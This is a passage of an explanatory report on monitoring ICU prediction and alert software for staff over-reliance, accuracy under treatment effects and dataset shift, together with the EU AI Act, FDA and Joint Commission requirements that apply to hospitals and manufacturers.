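If 900 suggestions were right, the doctors may have made no mistakes, or they may have accepted every wrong suggestion. If only 700 were right, they must have accepted at least 200 wrong ones. A rise in the acceptance rate is also ambiguous, because the software may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking it.

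For alerts, the figure also depends on whether "accept" means going to see the patient or starting treatment. In the example of 1,000 patient-shifts, the software gave 121 alerts, of which 24 were true. Staff who go to see 90% of the flagged patients are doing well. But if they start treatment for 90%, or 109 patients, at least 85 of those patients would not have had the event.

Clicks are also an unreliable record of what staff did. A nurse who closes a message because she is already at the bedside counts as having overridden it, while a colleague who clicks "will notify doctor" and then forgets counts as having accepted it.

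### Five measures

A unit can learn most of what it needs from five measures.

| Measure | How to collect it |
|---|---|
| Responses to correct and wrong outputs, counted separately | Reviewers judge a monthly sample without seeing how staff responded |
| Time to bedside review | Charted examinations or location badges, with some direct observation |
| Events without an earlier alert, and what staff did | Search the records for every event, then look back over the prediction horizon |
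| Alerts per nurse per shift | Message log combined with the staff rota |
| Accuracy by month and patient group | Compare stored outputs with later events |

In 30 days, the 20-bed unit in the example would have about 218 alerts, 43 of them true. It would have about 54 events, 11 of them without an alert. Reviewing 40 alerts and all 11 missed events at ten minutes per case would take about eight and a half hours a month.

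The first measure gives the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance for real patients, which training measures on recorded cases. Reviewers need a way to decide which outputs were wrong. For a risk alert, they can check whether the event followed. A treatment suggestion predicts no event, so the unit has to define in advance what makes a suggestion unsafe.

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) used old intensive care records to check a program that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses in sepsis. The check applied four safety rules based on expert opinion and earlier research. Under one rule, the highest vasopressor dose is unsafe if the patient's mean arterial pressure is already above 95 mmHg. Clinicians' decisions were unsafe under at least one rule at 2.2% of the 984,269 recorded time points, and the program's recommendations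 would have been unsafe at about 2.0%.

Rules like these can label a suggestion immediately, and the patient's later outcome doesn't affect the label. But they catch only extreme doses, which staff are already fairly good at stopping. They also label some reasonable decisions as unsafe. For example, a patient with a brain injury may need a high blood pressure. When pressure was below 55 mmHg, clinicians gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid in 54% of cases, perhaps because some of these patients were otherwise fairly well. A unit should therefore send such cases to a reviewer rather than count each as an error. Reviewers also need to read some suggestions that broke no rule, since errors that look plausible will be among them.

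To measure time to bedside review, the unit needs to know when somebody saw the patient. Nurses often chart several examinations at once, so an observer should check a few dozen charted times. The unit should also measure how often staff do scheduled examinations on time for patients without alerts. If that share falls from 90% to 70% for patients with low scores but stays at 90% for the others, staff are probably relying on the low scores. If it falls for both groups, a staff shortage is more likely.

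Reviews of missed events have to start from the events themselves because there is no alert to trace. The unit could list every unplanned intubation, cardiac arrest and unexpected death, plus any other type of event the software is designed to predict. For each, a reviewer would note the last score, any muted alerts, the last examination, and how long staff took to call a doctor after the first abnormal finding. Incident forms could also include a field for what the software showed beforehand, which would fill the gap in the records that Karraz and Shahin describe.

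Staff may respond slowly to an event the software missed because the absence of an alert reassured them, or because the events it misses are harder to spot. To help distinguish these explanations, the unit can run the software on records from the year before launch and find the events it would have missed. If staff took a median of 40 minutes to call a doctor in those cases and now take 70 in similar ones, they have probably come to rely on the software, unless staffing or the mix of patients has also changed.

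The average number of alerts per nurse can hide shifts with too many alerts, so the unit should also report alert numbers for the busiest tenth of nurse-shifts and compare both figures with its alert budget.

Monthly accuracy figures vary a lot by chance. If 43 of the month's 54 events had an alert, the measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 88%. A patient group with a tenth of the events would have five or six a month. The unit will need at least three months of data to judge its overall sensitivity. To judge sensitivity in a small group, it will need a year or more of data, or data from other hospitals.

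### When treatment changes the count

Successful treatment can make a correct alert look false. Suppose staff respond to the 24 true alerts in the example and prevent 10 of the events. The record would then show 14 true alerts and 107 false ones.

Treatment can also make a false alert look correct when the definition of the event depends on what doctors ordered, as the research definition of sepsis does. If alerts prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 10 patients who don't have sepsis but meet the rest of the definition, those alerts will look correct.

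| What staff do after alerts | Alerts counted as true | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the count | 24 of 121 | 20% | 80% |
| Prevent 10 events | 14 of 121 | 12% | 70% |
| Give 10 other patients the treatment that defines the event | 34 of 121 | 28% | 85% |

The software is the same in all three rows. Retraining the model on records from the second row could make it worse, because it would learn that patients with these warning signs usually do well, when they did well because staff treated them.

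Silent running avoids the problem by hiding the outputs, so alerts can't influence treatment. Doctors still treat patients on their own judgement, so the results show how accurate the software is under usual care, not what would happen without treatment. A few months of silent running before launch give the unit a baseline, but it becomes less useful as patients and treatments change. The unit could renew it by hiding the outputs in randomly chosen rooms, as in the ward trial of CoMET. This would also show whether the alerts help patients, but it would need ethical approval and would be hard to justify if the unit already has good evidence that the alerts save lives.

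Case review can continue while everyone uses the software. Two experienced clinicians read the record and judge whether the patient was getting worse at the time of the alert and whether treatment could explain the recovery. They are guessing what would have happened otherwise, and knowing the outcome may sway them. It helps to show them the record only up to the alert at first, include patients without alerts, and report how often they disagree.

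Counting correct predictions in two ways takes less work. The strict count includes only predicted events that happened, while the broad count also includes patients who received new treatment for the suspected problem. If the strict count gives a positive predictive value of 12% and the broad count gives 35%, the true value probably lies in between. That range is wide, but it would stop a manager from switching off useful software because of the 12% alone. The unit could set the baseline during silent running, do both counts every month, and have reviewers read the cases on which the counts disagree.

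### When patients, equipment or software change

The University of Michigan's hospital switched off version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the model was giving spurious alerts because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% around the start of the pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled.

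Some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Hospitals had postponed planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis. Even if the model still ranked patients by risk as well as before, a threshold that gave nurses a tolerable number of alerts in January could give them far too many in April.

Equipment changes can have similar effects. If a unit buys monitors that average the heart rate over a longer period, the recorded rate varies less, and a model that treats low variability as a warning sign gives every patient a higher score. If a software update cuts the link to the laboratory's lactate results and the model fills the gap with a normal value, scores fall. Nurses will probably complain about the higher scores within days, but they may welcome the lower ones because they get fewer alerts.

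The unit should check every day how many patients have data for each input, what the typical values are, and how many alerts the software gives. These checks can reveal a broken connection the same day, whereas a fall in measured accuracy may take months to show. But if a new treatment changes which patients deteriorate, the inputs may look normal while the predictions become wrong.

The triggers below are a proposal, and each unit would have to set its own limits.

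| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| An important input is missing or its usual range has shifted | Pause the affected scores until somebody has fixed the data |
| Alerts double, or fall by half, for three days without a known reason | Check inputs and patient mix; pause if nobody can explain the change |
| Sensitivity over a quarter is clearly below the agreed minimum | Change the threshold or pause the software, and tell staff what changed |
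| Accuracy is steady, but staff follow more wrong outputs or examine low-score patients late | Review workload, then retrain staff |
| The supplier plans a new version | Run it silently first and give staff a refresher before launch |

The unit has to track the system's accuracy and staff behaviour separately to know which of them has changed. A broken laboratory link needs a different fix from nurses examining patients late.

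A pause also has a drawback, because staff in the example unit would lose the alerts for 24 events every 17 days. During a pause, they would have to examine patients more often, as in a planned outage, and the screen would have to show clearly that the software is off. Somebody on every shift needs the authority to order a pause, so that staff can respond to a fault at 3 a.m. without waiting for a committee.

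### What laws and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes between *providers*, such as a software manufacturer, and *deployers*, such as a hospital using the software. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Article 4 of the Act used to require both groups to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy" (the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) now requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The measures must still take account of staff's training and experience, the setting, and the people affected. A general talk on AI for all hospital employees would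 therefore be a weak way to meet the duty in an ICU, though the new wording makes it harder to call any particular course inadequate.

Two other articles are more directly relevant to over-reliance. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output, disregard it, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider.

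The Omnibus postponed these two articles without rewording them. They apply to high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. This category includes devices that need assessment by an outside body, so it probably covers most ICU prediction software.

The European Parliament and Council also allow the European Commission to limit some duties where medical device law already protects people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. It could limit the manufacturer's duties under Article 14, but not the hospital's under Article 26. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the new requirements apply can also keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore install software in 2029 that was not designed to meet Article 14,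 so it should ask whether the software meets that article before buying.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains which decision software counts as a device. Software must meet four criteria to fall outside the definition. One is that it doesn't analyse medical images or continuous signals such as an electrocardiogram. Another is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

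The FDA's definition of automation bias covers errors of both commission and omission. The agency considers the bias stronger when people must act urgently, because they have less time to weigh other information. It therefore concludes that software for time-critical decisions fails the independent review criterion. This reasoning is plausible, although the FDA cites only a 2004 aerospace conference paper for the point about urgency. Its examples of devices include software that alerts staff to sepsis or uses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration. Most alerts an ICU might buy would therefore count as devices.

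To make recommendations reviewable, the guidance advises developers to state which data the software needs, describe the patients and results in validation studies, and show when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. Hospitals can ask for the same information about any product they are considering buying. The guidance doesn't require hospitals to train anyone, and it doesn't set out the rules that device manufacturers must follow.

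In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies, jointly published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI in healthcare. It recommends that healthcare organizations train staff for their roles, monitor AI tools after launch, assess risks and bias, and confidentially report safety events. The guidance is more relevant to an ICU course leader's work than the FDA's, but it leaves hospitals to choose their own measures and limits.

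| Text | Hospitals | Manufacturers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Support staff's AI literacy | Support their own staff's AI literacy | Binding now |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No direct duty | Design high-risk systems for effective human oversight | Binding for medical devices from 2 August 2028, with a grace period |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Assign trained overseers, monitor use, suspend it if there is a risk | No direct duty | Binding for medical devices from 2 August 2028, with a grace period |
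| FDA guidance, January 2026 | No duty | Explains which software counts as a device, but creates no duty itself | Non-binding |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI, 2025 | Recommends training, monitoring and reporting | No duty | Voluntary when published |
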